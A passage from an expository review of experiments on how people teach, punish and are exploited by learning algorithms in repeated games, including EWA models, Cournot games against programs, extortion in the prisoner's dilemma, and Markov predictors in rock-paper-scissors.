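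The training process is open to the same problem. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that needs no hand-written rules to compete against. It starts with a random rule, collects votes from people who have played under it twice, trains a better rule on simulated players that imitate those people, and repeats. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong hand-written ones. The method relies entirely on how people play and vote, so people who know their games will train the next version could play or vote to tilt it in their favour.

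## The third view: people anticipate, teach and punish

Someone who plays or votes to influence the next version of a planner is thinking about how the planner will respond to her. The learning rules fitted to human play, including basic EWA, don't capture this, because a player who follows them looks only at what has already happened and never considers how her move will affect the other side.

Some researchers doubt that people are easy to steer, because people also teach and punish. Economists call it strategic teaching when a player accepts a loss now to change what an opponent does later, and a person who does this to an algorithm is steering it. People will also punish a partner even when it leaves them worse off. A model that leaves out either behavior will overestimate how far rewards can move people.

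### Players who expect others to learn

Basic EWA has another gap. It predicts the same behaviour whether a player meets one partner forty times or a new partner every round, although only a lasting partner is worth teaching. Camerer and colleagues addressed both gaps by dividing players into two kinds. Adaptive players follow EWA. Sophisticated players know that others learn, forecast what they will do next and reply to the forecast. The model adds two parameters:

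- α (alpha) is the share of players who are sophisticated.
- α′ (alpha prime) is the share of players whom the sophisticated ones believe to be sophisticated.

A sophisticated player's forecast that her opponent will choose move *k* is

(1 − α′) × P(an adaptive player chooses *k*) + α′ × P(a sophisticated player chooses *k*)

A sophisticated player gets the first probability by applying the EWA formulas to her opponent's payoffs and experience. For the second, she works out what someone who reasons as she does would choose. She then picks her own move by the logit rule. If α is 0, everyone is adaptive and the model is ordinary EWA. If α and α′ are both 1, everyone reasons about everyone else and the model becomes the noisy equilibrium. A gap between α and α′ means sophisticated players misjudge how many others are like them.

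This player still looks only one round ahead. In the version with teaching, a far-sighted player forecasts several rounds, compares sequences of moves and picks the one with the highest total payoff. Another parameter sets the weight given to later rounds.

### Two rounds of teaching

Suppose two players earn nothing unless they pick the same option. If both pick A, the learner gets 10 and the teacher gets 5. If both pick B, the learner gets 8 and the teacher gets 10. The learner follows EWA with δ = 0.5, φ = 0.8, ρ = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and an experience weight of 1. His attractions start at 6 for A and 4 for B, so he picks B with probability 27 per cent.

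A teacher who cares only about the first round picks A, which earns her 0.73 × 5 = 3.7 on average, against 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for B. But she also knows how the learner will update. If she picks B and he picks A, he earns nothing and sees that B would have paid him 8. Half of the missed 8 is added to his running total for B, which becomes 0.8 × 4 + 4 = 7.2, while his total for A falls to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Dividing by the new experience weight of 1.4 gives attractions of 5.14 for B and 3.43 for A, and he picks B next with probability 70 per cent. If he also picks B in the first round, that probability is 91 per cent.

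| Teacher's plan | Her average payoff, round 1 | Chance that the learner picks B in round 2 | Her average payoff, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 3.7 | 3% | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| B, then B | 2.7 | 76% | 7.6 | 10.3 |

By teaching, she gives up about 1 in the first round and gains about 2.7 more in the second. Teaching works because the learner considers the payoffs he missed. If he ignored them (δ = 0) and picked A in the first round, his chance of picking B would rise only from 27 to 36 per cent.

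The table covers only the case where α′ is 0. Some opponents might be sophisticated too, and hold out for A in both rounds. Against them, playing B twice earns her nothing and playing A twice earns her 10. Teaching is therefore the better plan only if she thinks fewer than about 15 per cent of opponents will hold out.

### Beauty contests and loans

Camerer and colleagues fitted the two parameters to beauty contests, in which the player closest to a fraction of the average wins. An adaptive player moves toward the number that would have won the last round. If that number was 28 and the fraction is 0.7, a sophisticated player expects the others to move toward 28 and picks something nearer 20. Among newcomers, the estimates were about a quarter for α and zero for α′, so the players who looked ahead behaved as if nobody else did. Among people who had already played a similar contest, α was about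 three quarters and α′ about two fifths. Experience made more players sophisticated, but those players still underestimated how many others were.

The trust games test teaching directly. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender can learn how the borrower treated the earlier ones. If a lender keeps her money, both get 10. If she lends and the borrower repays, she gets 40 and he gets 60. If he defaults, she loses 100 and he gets 150. A few borrowers have different payoffs that make repaying the better choice, and lenders can't tell which borrowers these are.

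A lender should lend only if she thinks the chance of repayment is above 79 per cent. A borrower who defaults on the first loan and never gets another makes 150 + 7 × 10 = 220. One who repays seven times and defaults on the last loan makes 7 × 60 + 150 = 570. Each time he repays, he gives up 90 but teaches the lenders to keep lending.

In the standard economic account of such games, lenders rationally revise their beliefs about which type of borrower they face. Camerer and colleagues found that their model, in which lenders only learn and some borrowers teach them, predicted play better than a noisy version of that account. In a later version of the model, from *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho let the short-run players follow self-tuning EWA and allowed some long-run players to be short-sighted while others teach.

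Good predictions don't show that borrowers think this way, since a borrower who repays out of habit would have a similar record. Teaching can also help both sides. *Learning and Sophistication* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) cites an experiment with fixed pairs in which teaching a fast learner helped play converge.

### People against programmed learners

More direct evidence comes from an experiment that put people in the position of the steering algorithm. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) had people play 40 rounds against programs that followed known learning rules. Participants knew that they were playing a program and that its rule was fixed, but not which rule it was. Most of the 681 participants played online for a place in a high-score table, and 50 played in a laboratory for cash.

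In the game, each player is a firm that chooses how much to produce. The price falls by 1 for each unit either firm makes, so a firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns (108 − *q* − *r*) × *q*, as long as the price stays above zero. In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If one firm insists on making 54, its rival earns the most by making 27, and the leader then earns 1,458 and the follower 729.

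The table gives average outputs from the main online games. "Leading" here means making at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

| Program | How it chose its output | People's average output | Program's average output | First-time players who led | Repeat players who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Best reply to the person's last output | 52 | 28 | 19% | 32% |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the record of her past outputs | 46 | 32 | 13% | 11% |
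| Trial and error | Moved 4 units at a time, reversing when profit fell | 49 | 32 | 14% | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured outputs that had paid well, and their neighbours | 47 | 36 | 15% | 14% |
| Imitation | Copied whichever output had earned more in the last round | 46 | 48 | 15% | 11% |

Leading is a simple case of teaching. A person who switches from 36 to 54 while the best-reply program still makes 36 earns 972 in that round, 324 less than before. The program then drops to 27, and she earns 1,458 in each later round, 162 more than in equilibrium play. By the end of the third round she has recovered the loss. People who faced this program got ahead of it almost at once. Leading fictitious play takes more patience. After ten rounds of 36 and one of 54, its next output is still about 35. People got ahead of that program too, but gradually.

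One participant found a tactic with a higher expected profit than leading. This participant repeated the outputs 108, 70, 54 and 42, with slight variations, against the best-reply program. Producing 108 units floods the market and loses 108 points, and the program responds by producing nothing. The next three rounds earn 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 while the program raises its output again. The average is 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle. After two of the games, this participant left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". Another participant, who made 55 units in every round, ranked a few places higher, but only because the random part of the program's output happened to be favourable.

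High outputs alone would be weak evidence of teaching, because someone who simply enjoys beating a machine would choose them too. Dürsch and colleagues found better evidence by simulating a player who always knew the program's next move, including its random part, and made the most profitable reply for that round. People who had played before earned more than this simulated player against programs that used best reply, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. Prediction can't explain that, so they must have changed what the programs did. Luck helped a great deal against reinforcement learning, however. The top scorer earned 2,117 a round because the program had got stuck at an output of around 10.

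The finding also affects how to interpret a model's economic value, the extra money a player would have earned by following its forecasts. Single-round advice from best reply, fictitious play or reinforcement learning would have raised participants' profits substantially. But under this measure, money that a player deliberately gives up to teach an opponent is a mistake, so a high economic value can mean that people are considering later rounds that the model leaves out.

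Dürsch and colleagues say that people exploited every program except the imitator, by which they mostly mean that people earned more than the programs. The claim is weaker when measured against the equilibrium payoff of 1,296. First-time players earned slightly less than that on average against best reply, fictitious play, and trial and error. Returning players earned more than that against best reply and fictitious play, but online players chose whether to return, and the keener ones were probably more likely to.

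### Why imitation held out

Whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. If a person produces 54 units while the imitator produces 36, she earns 972 and it earns 648. It then copies her 54, and both earn nothing. If she cuts back to 27, she earns 729 and the imitator earns 1,458, so it does not copy her. She can teach it to produce more, which lowers her profit, but can hardly teach it to produce less. People earned less than half as much against this program as against programs that used best reply, fictitious play, or trial and error, and not even the best players reached the equilibrium profit. Some learned to be careful, and the share who opened with low outputs rose from 1 per cent of first-time players to 16 per cent of repeat players.

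The imitator's profits fell along with the person's. It was hard to exploit because every attempt to manipulate it left both players worse off.

People play differently against programs than against other people. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same game but human opponents, average output was 9 per cent below the equilibrium. Against the programs it was 33 per cent above, or 17 per cent above among the people who played for cash in the laboratory. The learning rules also described play between people much better than play against programs. Fairness may keep people from bullying one another, or they may expect a person to be more stubborn than a program. The experiment with programs shows what people can do to an opponent they know is a machine, but it probably overstates how much they teach each other.

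### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

An opponent can also be built so that it is costly to resist. An extortionate strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma ties the two players' average payoffs together, so that most of the gain from cooperating goes to the extortioner. Over a long game, whatever the person does, the payoffs satisfy

person's payoff − *P* = *s* × (program's payoff − *P*)

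Here *P* is what each player gets when both defect, and the program's designer picks *s*, a number between 0 and 1. If *s* = 1/3, the program gains three cents above *P* for every cent the person gains above it. Press and Dyson discovered these strategies, which depend only on what happened in the previous round.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested extortionate strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

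Their strongly extortionate program, with *s* = 1/3, defected in the first round and whenever the person had defected in the previous round. If the person had cooperated, it cooperated with probability 0.692 after its own cooperation and 0.538 after its own defection. Against someone who always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The person then earns 7/11 × 30 = 19.1 cents a round, and the program earns 7/11 × 30 + 4/11 × 50 = 37.3 cents. If the person always defects, both get 10 cents a round. Always cooperating therefore earns the person 9.1 cents more and the program 27.3 cents more, three times as much. Someone who wants only money should cooperate in every round and accept the smaller share.

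Hilbe and colleagues compared two extortionate programs with two generous ones. A generous program follows a similar equation, but with the 30 cents for mutual cooperation in place of *P*, so when cooperation breaks down, its payoff falls further below 30 cents than the student's. Each student played 60 rounds against one program, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program.

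| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average payoff per round (mild and strong version) | 20.8 and 19.2 cents | 23.5 and 23.7 cents |
| People's cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| People's cooperation, first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| People's cooperation, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |

The extortionate programs out-earned every person they faced but earned less than the generous programs. Students who faced the strong extortioner took home an average of €17.65, including a €10 fee. Without the fee, they earned about 13 cents a round, when full cooperation would have brought them about 19 cents. The program earned barely half of what it would have with a fully cooperative partner. Each 10 per cent reduction in a person's cooperation cost the program 2.9 cents a round and the person 1.1 cents.

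Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, driven by a wish for fairness. They considered whether people just needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, but argued against this because the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar financial incentives. In a questionnaire, more than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions.

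A simpler habit, returning like for like, could explain much of the difference. Across all four programs, people cooperated in 81.1 per cent of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0 per cent of rounds after it had defected. If everyone followed just those two rates, cooperation over a long game would be about 37 per cent against the extortionate programs and 63 per cent against the generous ones. The rates come from the same games, so this calculation is not an independent test, but it shows that people could have resisted the extortion without noticing it. After both sides defect, an extortionate program always defects again, so a player who returns like for like tends to keep defecting too, while a generous program sometimes cooperates, which gives the player a chance to resume cooperating.

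### Longer games and known machines

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) also paired people with extortionate and generous programs. When the game was long enough and people knew that they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. Once people had time to learn, they cooperated about equally with both, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up earning more than the mutual-cooperation payoff.

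Both changes are plausible reasons to stop resisting. A long game gives people time to learn that the program won't change and that they still do better by cooperating. People who know their opponent is a computer have nobody to punish. This weakens the case that fairness protects people from algorithms, because people resisted most when they didn't know their opponent was a computer and had only 60 rounds.

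Experiments in which people play each other instead of programs suggest that punishment works when the extortioner is hurt by it and has no other reason to persist. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortionate strategies are part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

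Extra rewards can make extortionate players less likely to give in to punishment. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous players, because their partners defected at their own expense. With a €10 bonus for competitive success, the extortionate players earned more overall, and they didn't become more cooperative over 49 rounds.

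Power over the partner has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which one player could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while players who had the same power but didn't extort earned 22.1.

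### What the other side can answer

Researchers who think that people can be steered may accept all this but reply that anticipation is uncommon. In the experiment by Dürsch and colleagues, only about 15 per cent of first-time players led consistently, though by a strict definition that misses subtler tactics. Sophisticated patterns like the four-step cycle were not very frequent. Only about a quarter of newcomers to the beauty contest looked ahead. People got better with practice, but someone who meets an unfamiliar algorithm hasn't practised with it.

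Teaching also requires giving up earnings early in the hope of earning more later. A player who leads the best-reply program gives up 324 points before gaining anything, and won't recover them if the game ends after a round or two. Sometimes teaching can't work at all. The extortionate programs in Hilbe's experiment used fixed probabilities, so a student who withheld cooperation gave up money with no chance of changing her opponent's strategy.

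An algorithm can model people's resistance, too. Someone who punishes by returning like for like follows a rule, and an opponent that knows the rule can take it into account. The trained trustee in the ten-round trust game did so when it repaid more to investors who had sent little. Sophisticated EWA models teachers, so an algorithm that used it could forecast which losses a person would accept and what she hoped to gain from them. Dürsch and colleagues add that programmers could make machines imitate revenge, which might deter people from trying to push the machines around.

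But detecting a pattern is easier than profiting from it. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) had people play against reinforcement-learning and EWA programs, and found that the programs were more sensitive to exploitable play than people were. According to Dürsch and colleagues, though, the programs adjusted too little to raise their earnings significantly.

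What an algorithm can learn about teaching also depends on its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their model of investors on games against a trustee that repaid at random. Nobody could have taught that trustee anything, so the records contain no examples of successful teaching. To learn how people act when teaching works, an algorithm would need data from games against people who were trying to change its behavior.

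## How predictable are people's moves in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies?

In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, players can't gain by cooperating, so how much an algorithm can win from a person depends mostly on whether she has habits it can predict. People do have such habits, which look weak in averages over many players but are strong in some individuals. Programs that search for these habits have won about 5 to 12 more rounds than they lost per 100 played against people.

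### Habits that many players share

Some groups of people play rock a little too often. For *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University in China into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs in every round. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. The students chose rock in 36 per cent of rounds, paper in 33 per cent and scissors in 32 per cent, after rounding. An opponent who always played paper would have won only 4 more rounds in 100 than they lost.

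The order of people's moves is more useful to an opponent. After a win, the students repeated their move much more often than they switched. When a win paid at least twice as much as a tie, students who lost were most likely to switch to the move that would have won, so someone who lost with rock against paper tended to play scissors next. Psychologists call this general pattern win-stay, lose-shift.

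Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had 31 people play 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. After a loss or a draw, the players switched more often than they stayed, and they leaned toward the move that would have beaten the computer's last one. After a win they stayed slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Their preference for rock, which they chose in 35.6 per cent of rounds, was not significant either.

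All these reactions fit one rule, which is to play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. If the opponent has just played scissors, a player who won with rock repeats it, and a player who lost with paper or drew with scissors switches to rock. Dyson and colleagues noticed this for scissors, which people tended to follow with rock whatever the result of the round. EWA includes this rule as a special case. Someone facing such a player should choose the move that his own last move would have beaten. If he has just played scissors, she will probably play rock, so he should play paper.

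Dyson and colleagues warn that some of these effects are small and suggest that their design may be partly responsible. The computer never exploited players' habits, and players won only a message on the screen. A player also has no reason to avoid patterns against a random opponent.

### Cycles in groups

Wang, Xu and Zhou also found that the mix of moves in a whole group drifted in a cycle, from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to slightly too much scissors, and back to rock. A full cycle took 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoff for a win. The cycling was no weaker in the second half of the game than in the first. If everyone had played the mixed equilibrium, there would have been no drift in either direction.

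One model of the cycles assumes that a player's next move depends only on whether she won, tied or lost the last round. Based on the players' measured reactions, it predicted between 0.017 and 0.035 cycles per round, and the actual averages were between 0.018 and 0.031. A model in which each player reacted only to her own last move predicted almost no cycling.

These cycles are weak evidence about any one player. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of this research, notes that a group can cycle even if no member prefers one direction of switching over the other. It also cautions that the model describes people's reactions but doesn't explain how they develop through learning.

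### Players who do the opposite

An average can hide habits that cancel each other out. In *Paper-Rock-Scissors*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez analysed 90 people who played 100 rounds online in fixed pairs. They changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium was to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Players had to discover the payoffs by playing.

As a group, the players chose rock in 31.8 per cent of rounds, paper in 34.8 per cent and scissors in 33.3 per cent, so they did not over-use rock. The averages also showed no win-stay, lose-shift pattern. Whether they had won, tied or lost, players repeated their last move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move it beats, each about a third of the time.

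The pattern varied between players. Zhang and colleagues tested each player separately and found that 36 of the 90 reacted to the result of the previous round, when only four or five would be expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Some of the 36 tended to stay after a win and switch after a loss, while others did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this second group may have expected their opponents to predict the common habit.

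Averaging across players can hide patterns that an opponent could exploit. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all players repeat a winning move half the time, and the other half repeat it one time in six. Both kinds choose equally between the other two moves. On average, players repeat a winning move one time in three, as they would if they played at random. But if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who knows which kind of player he faces can average 0.25 a round after she wins. If she has just won with rock and is the first kind, he plays paper, which wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. If she is the second kind, he plays scissors, which wins five times in twelve and loses two times in twelve.

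Zhang and colleagues also tested whether players' overall proportions of the three moves differed from one third each. Players' average distance from equal proportions was 0.14, significantly above zero. Even a perfectly random player would be about 0.07 away after 100 rounds, so a distance above zero isn't evidence that players favoured any move. But the measured distance was about twice as large, so many players did favour some moves.

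People also tend to choose options in equal proportions when the equilibrium requires unequal ones. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play against a computer that used its equilibrium strategy. In the zero-sum game, only a minority played in line with the equilibrium, while a larger number fit a model in which players choose each option equally often.

A person's habits can also change during a game. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, recorded 300-round games against a program that tried to predict each player. They looked for 54 simple rules, such as "after a loss, play rock", and found that players followed one rule closely for a while, then abruptly switched to another. Each player seemed to have their own set of rules. When the researchers applied the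 same method to a simulated player that moved at random, it found each rule only about as often as expected by chance. This switching would make a player's moves look almost random when averaged over the whole game, and a predictor that had just learned one rule would make errors when the player switched to another.

### The first guessing machines

In the 1950s, engineers built machines to exploit such habits. David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, described one in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). He thought a machine that could adapt to a changing environment might help the telephone industry, which had to serve many people with changing needs. SEER was his first step. It played matching pennies against people and used electrical relays for memory.

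*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how SEER worked. SEER sorted each round into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its move, and whether it had won the last round. For each situation it kept a counter between −3 and +3, which rose by one whenever repeating would have won and fell by one whenever changing would have won. If SEER had won both of its last two rounds in the current situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of them, it followed the counter three times out of four. If it had lost both, it chose at random, which limited its losses to a player who had worked out its method.

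Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays and described it in a 1953 memo. In the version that Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes, the person moves a lever left or right while the machine makes a secret prediction. The machine scores a point if its prediction is right, and otherwise the person does. It uses the same kind of eight situations, but defined from the person's point of view. One such situation is that she won, changed her move, and then lost. If she did the same thing the last two times she was in that situation, such as changing her move again, the machine predicts that she will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random.

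Hagelbarger reported that his machine and Shannon's played each other for several thousand games, and that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues recreated both in software, Shannon's machine won by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds.

These scores come from machines playing each other, so they don't measure how predictable people are. Breazu and colleagues write that the machines and their own predictor usually beat people too. But they give no figures and say they ran too few tests against people for the results to be statistically meaningful.

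### How a Markov predictor works

Modern programs use the same idea with more memory. A Markov model assumes that the next event depends only on the last few. To predict a player's move with a memory of *m* moves, a program does four things each round:

1. It looks at her last *m* moves.
2. It finds every earlier place where she made the same moves in the same order.
3. It counts what she played next in each case.
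4. It plays the move that would do best against those counts.

Suppose that in the first 11 rounds she played rock, rock, paper, scissors, rock, rock, paper, rock, scissors, rock, rock.

| Memory | Latest pattern | What followed it before | Prediction | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Rock | Rock three times, paper twice, scissors once | Rock | Paper |
| Two moves | Rock, rock | Paper twice | Paper | Scissors |
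| Three moves | Scissors, rock, rock | Paper once | Paper | Scissors |

If she now plays paper, the program with a memory of one move ties and the other two win. The program with a memory of two moves has learned her habit of playing paper after two rocks.

The program then adds paper to its counts and chooses its move for the next round. She has played paper twice before, and followed it once with scissors and once with rock. Rock is the best reply, because it beats scissors and ties with rock. The longer patterns ending in her latest paper give the same counts, so all three programs play rock.

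A program with a longer memory can find more complicated habits, but it has fewer examples of each pattern. There are 3 patterns of one move, 27 of three moves and 243 of five. In a 300-round game, a player who chooses randomly will produce each five-move pattern about once, which is almost no evidence to predict from. With ten moves there are 59,049 patterns, and most will never appear.

### A program that won nearly every match

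Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, combined Markov models with different memory lengths. Every model makes a prediction in each round, but the program uses only the model with the best score over the last few rounds, a window the researchers call the focus length. In one example, a model has a total score of 2 after eight rounds but 0 over the last five. The program instead uses a model that lost its first three rounds but scored 3 over the last five.

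The researchers tested the program on 52 students at Zhejiang University, who each played 300 rounds and knew they were facing an AI. The program used models with memories of one to five moves against 41 of the students, and one to ten moves against the other 11. The researchers say their strategy could beat more than 95 per cent of human opponents. One student who beat the program won by only 4 points, a margin luck could easily produce.

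The programs' margins of victory were less impressive than the share of matches they won. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the five-model program finished 37.4 points ahead on average, or about 0.12 a round, and the ten-model program finished 35.6 points ahead. If the rounds a program didn't win split evenly between ties and losses, a lead of 0.12 a round means it won about 42 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent by chance. A student who lost by 37 points earned about 5.6 yuan less than the 50 yuan she would have expected from random play.

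A small advantage per round is enough to win nearly every long match. Over 300 rounds, luck typically moves the final lead by about 14 points. If every student had been equally predictable, a program with an average lead of 37 points would have won more than 99 per cent of the matches. With the same advantage per round, it would win only about three quarters of 30-round matches.

Some students were much more predictable than others. One lost 198 rounds, drew 55 and won 47. The program's scores against the 41 students had a standard deviation of 33 points, more than twice what luck alone would produce.

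Different models also did well against different people. Wang, Huang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored against the moves of the 11 students who faced the larger program. Models with memories of two to five moves would have led by 38 to 48 points on average, and those with memories of eight to ten moves by 7 to 20. Against one student, the four-move model would have won by 107 points. Against another, the two-move model would have lost by 14 and the ten-move model would have won by 23.

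The combination of models beat the single models' average of 29.3 points, but each model with a memory of two to five moves would have done better on its own. With only 11 students, the differences between the best models could be luck, and choosing the best model after seeing the results gives it an unfair advantage. Still, the results don't show that switching between models is better than using a single memory of three or four moves.

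The students' over-use of rock explains little of the program's success. They chose rock about 107 times in 300 rounds and scissors about 97 times, so an opponent who always played paper would have finished only about 10 points ahead. Most of the 37 points must have come from patterns in the order of the students' moves.

### Programs that detected patterns but barely gained

Shachat and Swarthout's learning programs were better than people at detecting exploitable play, but gained little from it. The researchers first had pairs of people play games in which each player had two moves and the only equilibrium was mixed. They fitted two learning models, reinforcement learning and experience-weighted attraction (EWA), to the records of play, then had new people play against programs that used the fitted models.

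When a person played one move more often than the equilibrium requires, the program shifted toward the best reply, and the size of its shift closely matched the size of the person's deviation. Shachat and Swarthout contrast this with earlier experiments in which people faced a computer that chose its moves with fixed probabilities. In one, people began to exploit the computer only when it was more than 15 per cent away from the equilibrium, but many then switched entirely to the best reply.

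The programs' adjustments were much weaker. They did not earn significantly more than people in the same role in any of the six comparisons, and they earned significantly less in two. Shachat and Swarthout attribute the weak response to the fitted rules, which draw on many past rounds, so recent rounds have little effect on the scores. The rules also choose moves by probability, so even a clear difference between scores changes the program's play only slightly.

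Matching pennies shows how much a weak response gives up. If a person plays heads with probability *p* and the matcher plays heads with probability *q*, the matcher's average payoff is

(2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1).

Suppose the person plays heads 60 per cent of the time. A matcher who always plays heads earns 0.2 points a round on average. A matcher who notices the habit but plays heads only 55 per cent of the time earns 0.02. Over 200 rounds that comes to 4 points, far less than the 14 points or so that the total usually varies by luck.

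### Why the results differ

Wang, Huang and colleagues designed their program to win, while Shachat and Swarthout designed theirs to imitate people. The Markov program plays the move that beats the one its chosen model predicts, while the learning programs only lean toward the better reply. Reinforcement learning and EWA can detect that someone plays heads too often, but not that she plays heads after two tails. The Markov program counts what follows each pattern, and the students' play showed more of these patterns than simple preferences for one move.

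Responding strongly to an opponent's moves doesn't guarantee success. Shachat and Swarthout describe an experiment by Messick (1967) in which people played against fictitious play. People earned much more than the equilibrium payoff, and even more when the program used only the last five rounds. A program that responds strongly to simple counts of past moves is itself predictable. The Markov program probably avoided this because its choices depended on longer patterns and it kept switching between models, although a player who understood it might still have misled it.

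The experiments also used different games and comparisons, so they support different conclusions. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared their program's earnings with the equilibrium payoff of zero in rock-paper-scissors, while Shachat and Swarthout compared theirs with what people earned in the same role in games with two moves. People's play contains patterns that a program can profit from, but the learning rules that economists fit to average human play are poor tools for exploiting them.

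### How large is the exploitable part?

Estimates of how predictable players are vary a good deal. Arai and colleagues tested a much larger group than Wang, Huang and colleagues, and their program won by less. It predicted a player's next move from the last two moves on each side, using three simple artificial neurons, one for each possible move, and adjusted itself after every round. The 298 players they analysed lost by an average of 15.4 points over 300 rounds, or about 0.05 points a round. The standard deviation was 28.1, again about twice what luck alone would produce. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly three players in ten finished ahead of the program.

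Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed*, found a larger potential gain in recorded games. Students in an online game theory course each played 30 rounds of a card game with a partner and sent in the results. In each round, a red player and a black player each pick a king, 1, 2 or 3. Black wins if exactly one of them picks the king or if both pick the same number, and red wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose the king 40 per cent of the time and each number 20 per cent of the time, and black loses 40 per cent of rounds.

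Hirasawa and colleagues used data from more than 5,000 people, in which the black players lost 41.9 per cent of rounds, close to the equilibrium rate. They trained a recurrent neural network on 80 per cent of the data to predict red's next card. On the remaining 20 per cent, a black player who always chose the best reply to the network's forecasts would have lost only 30.9 per cent of rounds. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that player would have earned about 0.18 more per round than at equilibrium. People can therefore be very predictable even when win rates are close to equilibrium.

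| | People | Rounds each | How the researchers tested it | Gain over equilibrium per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arai and colleagues | 298 | 300 | Live games against the program | 0.05 |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues, ten models | 11 | 300 | Live games against the program | 0.12 |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues, five models | 41 | 300 | Live games against the program | 0.12 |
| Hirasawa and colleagues | More than 5,000 | 30 | Forecasts for recorded games between people | 0.18 |

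The groups, games and programs all differ, so the table can't show which program is best. Hirasawa and colleagues' figure, like the economic value of a learning rule, was calculated from recorded games, so it leaves out how red might react to losing more often. Their players were also unsupervised and had no prize money, so some may have played carelessly. Arai and colleagues analysed only 298 of the 1,370 people they recruited. They removed players who took less than 0.6 seconds a round, repeated a move more than 15 times in a row or paused too often, and the fast players had done noticeably worse. So the 0.05 applies to attentive players, and a casual player would probably lose by more.

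An experiment could reduce this uncertainty by having the same people play a Markov program, a trained neural network and a random opponent, in varying order and for real money. The researchers would need to fix the programs and the rules for excluding players in advance. They would also need to report the average gain per round, since the share of matches won depends heavily on match length. Live play would show how much of the gain measured on recorded games remains when people can react to losing.

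Measuring one person's predictability would take much longer than measuring a group's average. After 300 rounds, luck alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.09 per round, almost as large as the average gain that Wang, Huang and colleagues found. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take nearly 7,000 rounds, and the person's habits would probably change during that time.

Even a good experiment would set only a lower limit on how predictable players are, because a better program might find patterns that the tested ones missed. Researchers could estimate the upper limit by giving more data to increasingly flexible models until their forecasts for new players stopped improving. EWA falls well short of that limit. For the red player's choices in the card game, it achieved only about 31 per cent of the neural network's improvement over a forecast that used the same probabilities in every round.

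## Do people notice that they are being exploited, and can they escape?

The Markov program beat nearly every student it played, but only by a small margin per round. A losing student can drop the habit the program relies on, which brings her average back to zero, or work out what the program predicts and play against that prediction. Either way, she has little information beyond her wins and losses.

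### Eight bots with one habit each

Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, had 194 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. They told the students nothing about the opponent. Players earned 3 points for each win and lost 1 for each loss, and could see both scores throughout.

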